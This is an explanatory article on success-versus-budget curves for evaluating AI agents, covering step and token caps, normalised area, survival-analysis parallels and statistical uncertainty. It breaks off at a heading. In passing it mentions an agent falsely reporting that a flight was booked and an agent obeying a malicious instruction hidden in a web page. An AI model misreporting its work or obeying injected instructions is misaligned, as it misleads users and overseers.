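# Success-versus-budget curves for AI agents and the area under them

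## Agents, interaction budgets and the score at a single limit

A success-versus-budget curve shows how the share of tasks an AI agent solves changes with its budget, which is how much it may do before the evaluator stops it. The budget can be measured in steps, tool calls, or tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). The area under the curve summarizes the agent's success across a range of budgets in one number. Many evaluations publish only the success rate at a single budget, but two agents with the same score there can differ greatly at a smaller budget.

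### The agent loop

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text, keeps no memory between calls and cannot act. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, define an agent as a language model inside a loop. In each round, the agent reads the current state, chooses an action, carries it out and observes the result. The software that runs the loop, called the harness, passes the model's requests to the tools and manages the input the model receives in each round. Because an agent consists of a model and a harness, changing either can change the score.

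The word "agent" is loosely defined. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues note in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) that AI has traditionally defined an agent as anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, which would include a thermostat. They prefer to treat "agentic" as a matter of degree. For evaluation, what matters is repeated interaction. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes agent evaluations as tests of how well a model solves complex problems, such as debugging software, when it can use tools and respond to their results over many turns.

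Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the loop in the documentation for its agent-building software kit. The model receives a request, along with instructions and a list of tools. It answers with text, tool calls, or both. The harness runs the tools and adds their results to the conversation, and the model answers again. The loop ends when an answer contains no tool call. One pass through the loop is a step (Anthropic calls it a turn) and may contain several tool calls.

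This procedure is not guaranteed to end. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) maintains Inspect, a program for running evaluations. Inspect's documentation page *Setting Limits* gives two practical reasons for a limit: a model can get stuck on a task it has no realistic prospect of finishing, and a command can hang indefinitely. The other reason is cost. Kapoor and colleagues cite the coding agent SWE-Agent, whose developers capped each run at $4, and argue that without cost control an evaluation rewards whoever retries the most. In *RestoreBench* (2026), where agents repair power-grid calculations that fail to converge, the researchers limited each run to ten manoeuvres and 2,400 seconds to stop overlong runs and control cost. Those are sensible reasons for a limit, but they don't ensure that the success rate has levelled off by ten manoeuvres.

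### What a budget counts

Imagine an agent whose task is to find out why a shop's monthly sales report shows the wrong total, and to correct it. In step 1 it lists the files in a folder. In step 2 it opens three of them at once. In step 3 it edits one line of the script that computes the total and reruns the script, which takes four minutes. In step 4 it opens the new report and finds the right figure. In step 5 it calls no tool and writes a short message to say that the job is done. With invented but plausible sizes for the files and messages, the bill for this run looks like this:

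| Unit | Amount used |
|---|---|
| Steps | 5 |
| Tool calls | 7 |
| Tokens the model writes | 1,900 |
| All tokens, each counted once | 10,100 |
| All tokens, counted each time the model reads or writes them | 29,100 |
| Clock time | 6 minutes |
| Money | 7 cents |

The three token counts differ because the model has no memory between calls, so the harness resends the whole conversation at every step. The model therefore processes the files from step 2 three more times. Evaluators use all three counts. By default, Inspect counts all tokens, including repeated text, but it can also count only what the model writes. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes an allowance that counts each piece of text once. A limit of 15,000 tokens would stop the imagined run in step 4 if repeated text counts, and would leave a third of the tokens unused if it does not.

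The choice of unit can also favour one agent over another. Suppose a second agent does the same work but opens the three files one at a time, so it makes the same seven tool calls in seven steps instead of five. Under a cap of four steps, the original agent has repaired and checked the report, while the second has only finished reading the files.

Wiedmann and colleagues cap clock time because a step in their scientific tasks may be a quick file read or the training of a specialist model. They reject a token cap because it would constrain only the model's writing, and most of a run's time goes into executing code. But clock time also includes waiting, for instance when the model provider's servers are busy, so Inspect offers a separate limit on working time that excludes most such waits. If the six-minute sales-report run spent one minute waiting for a busy server, its working time was five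 minutes. Because prices fall, a cap of one dollar allows a longer run next year even if the agent hasn't changed.

### Cap, stated budget and use

"Budget" can mean a limit that ends the run, a limit that the evaluator tells the agent about, or the amount that the agent uses, and these three can easily differ.

The harness ends a run when it reaches the cap, whether or not the agent knows the cap exists. A run can still exceed its cap. For example, Anthropic's kit checks spending against a dollar cap only after each response arrives, so a run can overshoot by the cost of that response, and by more if helper agents are still working.

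A stated budget is information given to the agent. Anthropic's task budgets show the model a running countdown of its remaining tokens so that it can pace itself and finish cleanly. Anthropic labels them "advisory, not enforced", so the model may go over if stopping mid-action would do more harm than finishing. A separate setting enforces a limit on the length of each response. An evaluator can also combine a cap with a stated budget. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), the prompt lists the maximum number of turns, the turns already taken and the turns left. An agent that sees this count can skip a check or submit early when few turns remain, which an agent under a silent cap has no reason to do.

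Use is what a run consumed. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that audits code for security problems with a task budget of 100,000 tokens and finishes after using 19,000. So two agents with the same cap of 100 steps may do very different amounts of work, and raising the cap doesn't affect a run that ended before reaching it.

Some researchers apply a limit only when they score the run. Shao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable*, test agents that search a store of past conversations. They let a run continue past the search budget, but count it as a success only if the answer is right and the agent made no more than a set number of searches, two in their main experiments. *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026) uses a budget of tool calls only to gauge how much the agent uses its tools, and ends the run at a separate cap of 24 turns.

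### How a run ends

In some environments, such as RestoreBench, the software checks the result after each action and stops the run as soon as the goal is met. More often, the agent has to declare that it has finished, either by calling a special tool or by answering without a tool call.

An agent's declaration that it has finished a task can be wrong. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends with "Your flight has been booked". The agent has succeeded only if a reservation exists in the airline's database. An agent can also complete a task without reporting it. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), which tests agents in simulated physical surroundings, only the agent can issue the final report, and a run that reaches its step cap without one counts as a failure to report. The study therefore scores the state of the simulated world separately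 from the declaration. *WorldLeague* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2026), a set of simulated robot tasks, makes the declaration one of the goals in tasks that require it.

Evaluators also disagree about how to score a run that hits the cap. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes grading timed-out runs on Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks, by the state the agent left behind. Wiedmann and colleagues give no score to a run without a submitted answer. If the sales-report agent is stopped after step 3, the report is already correct, but the agent has neither checked it nor declared it finished. This run passes under the Terminal-Bench rule but does not count as completed under the rule of Wiedmann and colleagues. The two rules can therefore produce different curves from the same runs.

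A run can also crash because the connection to the model drops or the isolated computer on which the agent works breaks down. *Benchmarks as Software* removes such runs before it sorts outcomes, to avoid confusing infrastructure faults with the agent's behaviour. *PAST-Bench* (2026), a test of personal assistants, gives a crashed run a score of zero and does not repeat it. Zero seems harsh when a server is at fault, but filtering can discard runs in which the agent itself crashed the machine. Malformed commands are easier to attribute to the agent, since it wrote them, and *Done, But Not Sure* ends a run after too many of them.

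### Why a failure at the cap is ambiguous

When an agent gives a wrong answer and stops, the evaluator knows that the attempt failed. If the cap stops the agent first, the evaluator knows only that it had not succeeded yet. It may have been repeating the same steps without progress, or it may have been one step from the solution.

Statisticians call this kind of observation censored. If a medical trial closes while a patient is still alive, the doctors know the patient survived at least that long, but not how much longer the patient will live. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treats runs stopped at a step cap in the same way. This works only if the evaluator fixes the cap in advance, regardless of what the agent appears to be doing. If someone instead stops the runs that look hopeless, the stopped runs are no longer a fair sample, because the fact that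 a run was stopped gives information about whether it would have failed.

When a run hits its cap, the agent may have been stuck, or it may have had the ability to finish but too small a budget. Both readings are reasonable. AISI's documentation focuses on the first, while AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an article by the institute's evaluation researchers, emphasizes the second. A fixed cap also affects tasks unevenly, because it cuts off the longest ones first while short ones still get a full attempt. Shao and colleagues similarly caution that exceeding their search budget does not show that a question is "intrinsically unanswerable".

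A transcript can help show whether an agent ran out of steps or couldn't do the task, for instance if it repeated the same failing command twenty times. Otherwise the evaluator has to let the agent run longer. An agent that fails at 30 steps but succeeds at 45 was short of steps, but if it also fails at 60, the evaluator still can't tell whether more steps would help. The ambiguity hardly matters to a company that can afford only 30 steps per task, because the agent doesn't do the job within that limit.

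### One score as one point on a curve

Suppose an evaluator gives agent A 100 tasks and stops every run at 50 steps. If the agent solves 60 tasks, its benchmark score is 60%. This score depends on both the agent and the step cap. Agent A might solve only 20 tasks with a cap of 10 steps, and 70 with a cap of 200.

A success-versus-budget curve plots the share of tasks an agent solves against its budget. The curve usually starts near zero, since few tasks worth testing can be solved in one or two actions. It rises as the budget becomes large enough to complete more tasks, and may eventually flatten when the agent cannot solve the remaining tasks at any budget tested. An ordinary benchmark score is the curve's height at one budget and does not show the curve's slope there. If the curve is still rising where the evaluation stops, then, as AISI points out, the score is a lower bound on what the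 agent can do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) similarly argues that evaluators should report capability as a function of the computing power a model may use, because a low score at one restrictive budget may reflect the test setup.

Agent B also solves 60 tasks at 50 steps, so the benchmark scores are tied, but it already solves 55 at 10 steps. Anyone who can run the agents for only a few steps would prefer B, but would need to see the left part of the curve to know that. The area under the curve averages its height over a range of budgets, so it can reflect the difference if that range includes small budgets.

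### Robustness to interaction limits

Robustness to interaction limits is the share of an agent's successes that remains when its interaction budget shrinks. When the budget falls from 50 steps to 10, agent A keeps a third of its successes and agent B keeps more than nine tenths. A robust agent can still be a poor one, since an agent that solves five tasks in 100 at both budgets loses nothing but is nearly useless. The area under the curve depends on both the success rate and robustness, so a large area alone does not prove that an agent is robust.

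An agent can be robust in this sense because it works quickly or because it changes its plan when steps are scarce. To change its plan this way, it has to know or guess the budget, so interpreting a curve depends heavily on whether the agent was told its budget or stopped by a silent cap.

Consistency across repeated runs is a different property. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines it as behaving the same way when the agent runs several times under identical conditions. An agent that always needs exactly 12 steps for a task is perfectly consistent, but under a cap of 10 it fails however many attempts it gets. Another agent might succeed on only half its attempts, but always within four steps. Its results are inconsistent, but the cap of 10 does not lower its success rate. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026)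 puts the number of independent attempts on one axis and the rounds of interaction allowed per attempt on another.

Rabanser and colleagues also measure robustness, meaning that performance holds up when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions. They do not include a shrinking budget among these conditions, but their general question, whether a system degrades gracefully or fails abruptly, applies well to one. Their study leaves out deliberate attacks, and a step cap does not test resistance to them either, so an agent that keeps all its successes at 10 steps may still obey a malicious instruction hidden in a web page.

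## What the curve and its area measure

An evaluator needs one number per task to draw a success-versus-budget curve: the budget that the run has used when it first solves the task. Call this cost kᵢ for task i, and let it be infinite if the agent never solves the task. With n tasks, the height of the curve at budget b is

S(b) = (number of tasks with kᵢ ≤ b) / n

For example, two new agents, A and B, might attempt the same ten tasks with up to 50 steps per task. Agent A is quick but gets stuck on four tasks. B solves two more tasks than A but is slow.

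| Agent | Steps at first success | Tasks never solved |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5, 10, 10, 15, 15 | 4 |
| B | 20, 20, 25, 25, 30, 30, 35, 35 | 2 |

A's curve rises to 0.2 at step 5, 0.4 at step 10 and 0.6 at step 15, and then stays flat. B's curve is at zero until step 20 and reaches its final height of 0.8 at step 35. The winner therefore depends on the cap:

| Cap | Success of A | Success of B |
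|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 30 steps | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 50 steps | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EMPIRIC*, plot curves of this kind for agents that plan a robot's movements in five simulated settings. They consider the curves more informative than the average number of steps, because a failed run can end early and make a poor agent look efficient. They also use the curves to find the number of steps by which an agent has solved 60% of its runs. In every setting, their own agent reached 60% in fewer steps than any baseline that reached it. They do not compute the area under the curves.

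### From the curve to the area

The normalised area is the average height of the curve between 0 and an endpoint B:

area = (1/B) × ∫₀ᴮ S(b) db

All the curves in a comparison have to end at the same budget. *AgentBalance* (2025), for instance, cuts its curves off at a shared maximum budget before computing their areas.

The integral reduces to simple arithmetic. Start with a single task. Its own curve is 0 until the agent solves it at cost k, and 1 from then on. Up to the endpoint, the region under this curve is a rectangle of height 1 and width B − k, so its normalised area is (B − k)/B, or 1 − k/B. If the agent solves the task only after the endpoint, or never, the region is empty and the area is 0. Both cases fit into one expression, max(0, 1 − k/B). The full curve S(b) is the average of the n single-task curves, and the area under an average of curves is the average of their areas. So

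area = (1/n) × Σ max(0, 1 − kᵢ/B)

The unsolved tasks add nothing to this sum. The solved ones make up a share S(B) of all tasks, and if their mean cost is k̄, each contributes 1 − k̄/B on average. That gives

area = S(B) × (1 − k̄/B)

The first factor is final success. The second, earliness, is the average share of the budget left when the agent solves a task. A uses an average of 10 steps on the tasks it solves, so its area up to 50 steps is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. B uses an average of 27.5 steps, so its area is 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.36. Adding up rectangles under A's curve gives the same result. Five steps at height 0.2, five at 0.4 and 35 at 0.6 add up to 24, which is 0.48 when divided by the 50-step budget.

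A therefore has the larger area even though B solves more tasks. The formula fixes the trade-off between solving more tasks and solving them sooner. With an endpoint of 50, solving one more task at step 40 raises the area as much as solving a task the agent already solves ten steps sooner, while a new success at step 50 adds nothing.

### When the formula holds

The derivation assumes that each task is either solved or unsolved, and that a solved task stays solved. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* builds its curves this way, with tokens as the budget. A run counts as a success from its first correct submission onwards, even if the model later submits something worse.

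To see how much that rule matters, the researchers also tried counting only the first or only the last submission in runs where the models got no feedback on their answers. Solve rates fell on most of the benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, because models reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs, the choice of rule made no difference because models that had found a correct repair kept it. If only the latest submission counts, a task can drop out of the solved group as the budget grows. The curve can then fall, and a single cost per task no longer describes it. The curve still has an average height, but the product formula does not give it.

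HealthBench gives partial credit instead of marking answers right or wrong, so the calculation needs a small change. The study counts a run's score as zero until the run reaches its best score, and as that best score afterwards. Each run then contributes its best score times max(0, 1 − k/B) to the area. Suppose a run with a cap of 10 million tokens scores 0.5 after 1 million tokens and 0.6 after 4 million. It contributes 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, because the earlier score of 0.5 isn't counted. Crediting the best score so far would give 0.51.

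The formula also assumes that the agent acts the same way under every cap. An agent that knows its budget may act differently as the cap changes, and then one list of costs cannot produce the whole curve. An evaluator can still run the agent separately at each budget and average the results.

### A budget drawn at random

Suppose that an agent will have to stop at some point in the first 50 steps, and that every stopping point is equally likely. A task that takes it 10 steps gets solved if the stop comes later than that, which has probability 0.8. In general the probability is 1 − k/B, the task's contribution to the area. So the normalised area is the success rate to expect when the budget is a uniform random draw from the range: 48% for A and 36% for B. (If the budget has to be a whole number from 1 to 50, the figures are 49.2% and 37.6%.)

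Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden (2022) derive this score from the theory of rational choice in *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions*. They consider algorithms that always answer correctly if they finish but take varying amounts of time. They prove that a person whose ranking of such algorithms satisfies six axioms must be maximising the average of a utility that never rises with running time and is zero once time runs out. The shape of that utility depends on the person's situation. Someone who knows the cap and only cares whether the answer comes before it should rank algorithms by the share of problems they finish in time, which is the ordinary benchmark score at one budget. Someone who faces an unknown cap, uniformly distributed between zero and a maximum, should use a utility that falls in a straight line from 1 at zero running time to 0 at the maximum. The average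 of that utility is the normalised area.

Graham and colleagues recommend the uniform distribution when a person knows only the cap's range, because any other distribution would add an assumption. They recommend other choices when the person knows something different, such as a utility that decays exponentially when only the average cap is known.

For AI agents, the uniform assumption is often implausible. In the example, it gives a tenth of the weight to budgets under five steps, where neither agent has solved anything. A company that always allows 50 steps and pays almost nothing for them should ignore the area and choose B, whose curve is higher at 50 steps.

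If steps do cost money, the area matters again. With a cap of 50 steps, a cost of one cent per step, and failed runs that use the whole cap, A spends an average of 26 cents per task and B spends 32. Average spending is the cost of a full run times one minus the area, which for A is 50 × (1 − 0.48) = 26 cents. B solves an extra fifth of the tasks for an extra six cents per task, so it is the better buy if a solved task is worth more than 30 cents. A buyer who knows the cap therefore needs both final success and the area, and how much each matters depends on what a solved task is worth.

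Graham and colleagues object to ranking algorithms by their average running time with long runs cut off at a known cap, because such a ranking implies that solving the problem has no value in itself. The objection applies to the area too, because the area and the capped average always rank agents in the same order. But it applies only to a person who knows the cap. Their uniform case gives the same ranking for a person who doesn't know the cap and cares only about getting the solution, not about how many steps it takes. So the area can be a sensible score for this person and an absurd one for someone who knows the cap.

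The spending figures also depend on failed runs lasting until the cap, but many agents give up sooner. Giving up early on a failed task doesn't change the area, so an agent that abandons a hopeless task at step 6 gets the same zero for it as one that continues to step 50.

### Higher everywhere, or crossing

If one agent's curve is at least as high as another's at every budget, and higher at some, any weighted average of the heights puts that agent ahead, or level if all the weight falls on budgets where the two tie. Decision theorists call this relation first-order stochastic dominance. In that case the area isn't needed to tell which agent is better, but it can show how large the advantage is under a uniform weighting.

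Dominance is a relation between whole curves, so the weaker agent may still be faster on some tasks. If one agent solves two tasks at steps 5 and 10, and another solves the same tasks at steps 12 and 6, the first agent's curve is never lower, but the second agent solves the second task sooner.

When the curves cross, each agent wins under some weighting, because the weight can be put on budgets where that agent leads. In the example, A leads between steps 5 and 30, the two tie until step 35, and B leads from there to 50. The area between the curves is 9 where A leads and 3 where B leads (in steps times share of tasks). Dividing the difference of 6 by 50 gives A's margin of 0.12. B overtakes A once each budget of 35 steps or more gets over three times the weight of each smaller one. Under the uniform draw, 30% of jobs have budgets that large. If the true share is above about 56%, with budgets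 spread evenly within each group, B is the better agent.

Graham and colleagues tested how much the weighting matters, using programs that solve logic problems. They rescored one track of the 2021 International SAT Competition under several utility functions, and each function produced a different top three. They also compared 972 settings of one solver on about 20,000 problems and picked the best setting for each utility function. The setting that was best for a uniform cap achieved 99.8% of the best possible score under one alternative weighting, but only 73% and 65% under two others. A wrong guess about the distribution of budgets can therefore lower the score very little or substantially, and it is hard to know which without looking at the curves. These were conventional solvers, but the same arithmetic applies to running times from any system, including AI agents.

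### The same quantity in medical statistics

Medical statisticians have long used this area. In a clinical trial, the survival curve shows the share of patients still alive at each point in time. The area under it up to a chosen horizon is called the restricted mean survival time. It is the average time patients live, counting only time up to the horizon.

In 1949, Irwin's *The Standard Error of an Estimate of Expectation of Life* defined the expectation of life limited to n years as the integral of the survival curve from 0 to n. The worked example came from experiments that involved painting the skin of mice with tar. The event was a tumour instead of a death, so the integral measured how long a mouse would stay free of tumours, on average, if nothing else killed it first. Limited to 25 weeks, this expectation was 15.4 weeks, with a standard error of 0.6.

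Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, propose the measure as an alternative to the hazard ratio, the usual way to compare two treatments. A hazard ratio of 0.75 means that patients on the new treatment die at three quarters of the rate of patients on the other. A single ratio makes sense only if it stays about the same throughout the trial. If surgery kills some patients early and helps the survivors later, for example, the ratio depends on how long the doctors follow the patients. The restricted mean needs no such assumption, but Royston and Parmar insist that researchers state the horizon. Crossing curves cause the same trouble here as they do for agents. *Augmenting the logrank test in the design of clinical trials* notes that the difference in restricted means could change sign if the survival curves cross before the horizon.

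To translate this to agents, let the event be the first success and let the budget used take the place of time. The tasks that "survive" at budget b are the ones still unsolved, a share of 1 − S(b). Therefore

area = 1 − (restricted mean cost to first success) / B

For A, the restricted mean is (60 + 4 × 50)/10 = 26 steps, which gives an area of 1 − 26/50 = 0.48. For B, it is 32 steps. A shorter restricted mean is better for an agent, whereas a longer one is better in studies of patient survival. Steps are also easier to picture than area. The difference of 0.12 in area means that B takes six more steps per task, on average, to reach either success or the cap.

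Survival-analysis software borrowed from medicine can overstate an agent's success if abandoned tasks are treated like patients who left a trial. When a patient moves away during a trial, the Kaplan-Meier method, the standard way to estimate a survival curve, drops that patient from the group from then on. In effect, it assumes that the patient would have fared like those who remained. That assumption is reasonable for a run that stopped because a server failed, but not for one that the agent abandoned, since that attempt will never succeed. Suppose A had abandoned each of its four failed tasks at step 4. Treating those runs like patients who moved away would leave only six tasks, all of which A solves by step 15, so its curve would climb to 100% and its area would rise from 0.48 to 0.80. An abandoned task should instead be recorded as needing an infinite budget.

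### Does the area measure robustness?

Because the area mixes final success with earliness, two agents can have the same area and still cope very differently with a tight cap.

A third agent, C, solves all ten tasks, each at exactly step 26. Its area is 1 × (1 − 26/50) = 0.48, the same as A's. But under a cap of 20 steps, A still solves every task it can ever solve, while C solves none. *Automatic Generation of Attention Rules For Containment of Machine Learning Model Errors* (Ackerman, Bendavid and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the same point with a different budget, the share of the data that a rule sets aside for special treatment. Its curves plot the share of a classifier's mistakes that the rule catches against that budget. It scores each rule by a normalised area, which can be the same for two quite different curves.

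Retention, S(b)/S(B), measures robustness more directly. It is the share of final success that remains at a smaller budget b. When the cap falls from 50 steps to 20, agent A keeps all of its successes, agent B keeps a quarter and agent C keeps none.

*MemCo* (2026) gives real figures for this calculation. It compares a memory-based method with a baseline labelled ICL (the usual abbreviation for in-context learning, where the model works from examples in its prompt). Both use the same language model on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, with limits of 10, 30 and 50. The success rates are percentages, and the last column is calculated from them.

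| Method and rooms | Limit 10 | Limit 30 | Limit 50 | Kept from 50 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICL, familiar layouts | 36.4 | 79.7 | 92.2 | 39% |
| MemCo, familiar layouts | 65.6 | 96.1 | 96.4 | 68% |
| ICL, new layouts | 28.6 | 79.7 | 95.7 | 30% |
| MemCo, new layouts | 51.4 | 97.5 | 100.0 | 51% |

At a limit of 50, the two methods differ by only about four points on either kind of layout. At 10, the gap is 29 points on familiar layouts and 23 on new ones. Both methods do slightly better on new layouts than on familiar ones at 50, the largest limit, but retention shows that they lose more of that success on new layouts when the limit shrinks.

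Retention depends on which small budget one picks. When the budget falls from 50 to 30, ICL keeps 86% of its success on familiar layouts and MemCo keeps nearly all of it, so both look fairly robust from that comparison alone. Averaging retention over all budgets from 0 to B avoids having to pick one. This average equals the area divided by final success, S(B), which is the earliness factor from the product formula. It is 0.8 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.48 for C. Dividing the area by S(B) therefore gives a measure of robustness, but one that hides differences at particular budgets. B and C score nearly the same, although at 25 steps B keeps half its successes and C keeps none.

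Any ratio of this kind can make an agent look less robust because it improved. Suppose that an improved version of A also solves a seventh task, at step 45, and performs exactly as before on the other six. Final success rises to 0.7 and the area rises slightly, to 0.49, but earliness drops from 0.8 to 0.7, and retention at 20 steps drops from 100% to 86%.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* faces this problem when it compares older and newer models. It measures separately how many tasks a model can solve and how many output tokens it needs for the ones it solves. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks in that analysis, but used significantly fewer tokens per solved task on only four. The researchers warn that the second comparison may understate the progress, since newer models also solve harder tasks, which may take more tokens. They therefore repeated it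 on the tasks that every model had solved, and the overall pattern held. Retention can likewise be computed on only the tasks that both agents solve by the endpoint. It also helps to report the two success rates next to the ratio, because the ratio is mostly noise when there are few successes.

### How sure can one be of a difference?

Ten other tasks of the same kind would have given A and B different curves. Error bars at each budget are a poor guide to how much the curves would change, because the points on a curve are not independent. A task solved at step 5 also counts as solved at every later step, and A's success rates at 15 and 50 steps come from the same six solved tasks. An analyst who treats 50 points on the curve as 50 independent results will be far too confident. Irwin's formula for the standard error accounts for this dependence in survival curves. If every run lasts until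 success, failure or the cap, the covariance between the success rates at a smaller budget b and a larger budget c is S(b) × (1 − S(c))/n.

The area is the average of one score per task, max(0, 1 − kᵢ/B), so the usual standard error of an average applies when the tasks are independent. Royston and Parmar note the same for trials in which nobody drops out before the horizon. For agent A, the ten task scores are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 and four zeros, which gives an area of 0.48 with a standard error of 0.13. For agent B, the standard error is 0.07.

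The uncertainty of the difference between two agents also depends on which tasks each of them solves. Suppose the six tasks A solves are the six that B solves fastest, in the same order. Then A is ahead by 0.3 on each of those six, behind by 0.3 on two others and level on the last two, and the standard error of the average difference is 0.08. Ignoring the pairing and combining the two agents' separate standard errors would give 0.15. If A instead fails on the four tasks that B solves fastest, the standard error can be as high as 0.19. The two published curves would look identical in all these cases, so a reader needs the results for each task to work out the uncertainty of the difference.

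A paired bootstrap handles all of this without special formulas. Each resample consists of ten tasks drawn at random from the original ten with replacement, so some tasks can appear more than once and others not at all. Both agents' areas, and the difference between them, are computed from their costs on those tasks, and the procedure is repeated several thousand times. When the tasks line up as in the first case, A has the larger area in 91% of resamples, and the middle 95% of the differences run from −0.03 to 0.27. Ten tasks are therefore too few to be confident that A's lead of 0.12 would hold up on other tasks, even for someone who accepts the uniform weighting. The same resamples also give a range for retention, which is a ratio and so has no equally simple standard error.

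If the agents attempt each task several times, resampling should keep the attempts at each task together. With five runs on each of 100 tasks, resampling the 500 runs as if they were unrelated would make the interval too narrow, because attempts at the same hard task tend to fail together.

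## How the budget grid, the scale and the endpoint change the result

The choice of endpoint, scale or measured budgets can change which agent has the larger area under the curve, even if the agents do exactly the same things. The examples below use two agents on the same ten tasks. Agent A solves six, at steps 5, 5, 10, 10, 15 and 15. Agent B solves eight, two each at steps 20, 25, 30 and 35. If the range runs from 0 to 50 steps, every step counts equally, and the evaluator knows exactly when each agent solved each task, A's area is 0.48 and B's is 0.36.

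### Moving the endpoint

Suppose neither agent solves anything more, however long it runs. Both curves are then flat from step 35 onwards, and the product formula gives an area of 0.6 − 6/endpoint for A and 0.8 − 22/endpoint for B.

| Endpoint (steps) | Area of A | Area of B |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| 80 | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| 100 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| 200 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
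| 1,000 | 0.594 | 0.778 |

A has the larger area at every endpoint from just above 5 steps up to 80, and B has the larger area at every endpoint after that. At step 35, A's area is larger by 9. B's curve is 0.2 higher from there on, so B's area takes another 45 steps to catch up.

As the endpoint moves further along the plateau, the earliness factor approaches 1 and the area approaches the final success rate. At an endpoint of 1,000 steps, the factor is 0.99 for A and 0.97 for B, so reporting the area is almost the same as reporting only the final success rate.

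Results from *ERLT* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrate how the length of the budget range affects the area, although the horizontal axis counts training attempts rather than steps within one attempt. The researchers trained a robot to insert a ribbon cable, using several methods and 90 attempts for each. Two of the methods succeeded in all of their last ten attempts, but their normalised areas were 0.710 and 0.484 because one learned sooner. If the range had been twice as long and both methods had stayed at 100%, the areas would have been 0.855 and 0.742, halving the gap without any change in how either method learned.

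Contests between logic solvers involve the same trade-off. Graham and colleagues quote the organisers of the 2009 SAT Competition, who said that whether a faster solver's speed could make up for failing one more problem probably depends on the user. The 2021 competition counted each failure as twice the time limit. Under that rule, with a cap of 50 steps, A averages 46 steps per task and B averages 42, so B wins. If a failure counts as 50 steps instead, A averages 26 and B averages 32, so A wins.

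Doubling the penalty ranks agents by the sum of their area and their final success. This ranking suits a population in which half the users have exactly 50 steps and the other half have a budget drawn evenly from 0 to 50. But the factor of two is arbitrary, as Graham and colleagues point out, and the penalised average can fall when the cap rises. B's average drops from 42.2 to 36 when the cap rises from 34 steps to 35, because two failures that counted as 68 steps each become successes that count as 35 each.

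### Measuring at only a few budgets

An evaluator with a full record of every run knows where the curve jumps and can calculate the area under it exactly by adding up rectangles. If the evaluator instead runs the agent separately under each budget cap, they know the curve's height only at those caps and have to estimate the rest of the curve.

Over the range from 10 to 50 steps, the exact areas are 0.575 for A and 0.45 for B. With caps of 10, 30 and 50 steps, the evaluator would measure success rates of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6 for A, and 0, 0.6 and 0.8 for B. The trapezoid rule joins neighbouring points with straight lines. For A, the average height is 0.5 over the first 20 steps and 0.6 over the next 20, which gives an area of 0.55. For B, the two averages are 0.3 and 0.7, which gives 0.50. With this grid, A's lead is therefore 0.05 instead of 0.125.

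The straight lines treat the successes between two caps as evenly spread. A's two successes between 10 and 30 both came at step 15, before the midpoint, so the rule underestimates A's area. Most of B's came after the midpoint, so the rule overestimates B's area.

The alternative is to draw the curve as steps. A cautious evaluator holds each measured success rate until the next budget cap, which assumes that all the new successes arrive exactly at that cap. An optimistic evaluator raises the curve to the next measured rate immediately after each cap.

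| Rule, with caps of 10, 30 and 50 | Area of A | Area of B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old height until the next cap | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Trapezoid | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Jump to the new height at once | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Exact area | 0.575 | 0.45 |

The optimistic rule puts B ahead. As long as a curve never falls, its exact area lies between the cautious and optimistic figures. So from these three caps we know only that A's area is between 0.50 and 0.60 and B's is between 0.30 and 0.70, and either could be larger. The trapezoid rule gives only the midpoint of each interval, which leaves out this uncertainty.

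With evenly spaced caps, the width of the interval is the spacing times the curve's total rise, divided by the width of the range, so halving the spacing halves the interval. Caps every 5 steps from 10 to 50 narrow the intervals to 0.575–0.60 for A and 0.45–0.55 for B, which puts A clearly ahead, but this takes nine sets of runs instead of three. The bounds also fail if the true curve falls at any point as the budget grows, which can happen when an agent knows its budget and uses a larger one badly. Chance can also make a curve from separate runs dip.

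On an uneven budget grid, a plain average of the measured success rates can rank agents in the wrong order. Suppose the evaluator uses caps of 10, 20, 40 and 80 steps. A scores 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, with a plain average of 0.55. B scores 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, with a plain average of 0.45. But B has the larger exact area from 10 to 80, at 0.600 against 0.586 for A. The plain average gives half its weight to the caps of 10 and 20, although the interval between them is only a seventh of the range. The trapezoid rule weights each interval by its width and ranks the agents correctly, with 0.586 for A and 0.614 for B.

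Grids that double at each point are common, with good reason. In *BUDGETBENCH*, Rao and Jaggi (2026) compare ways of managing an agent's memory at 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. Their budget limits the text a model may read in one call rather than what an agent may do in a whole attempt, but the design question is the same. They want operating points that different studies can share and that show where one method overtakes another or where more text makes the results worse. They ask evaluators to report every budget, even those where a method exceeds the limit, because a missing entry makes the comparison ambiguous.

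Averaging five such scores gives each a weight of 20%. The trapezoid rule on a linear axis would instead give 3% to the score at 2,000 tokens and 40% to the score at 16,000. Either weighting may be right for some purpose, but using one without deliberately choosing it is a problem.

### Linear or logarithmic budgets

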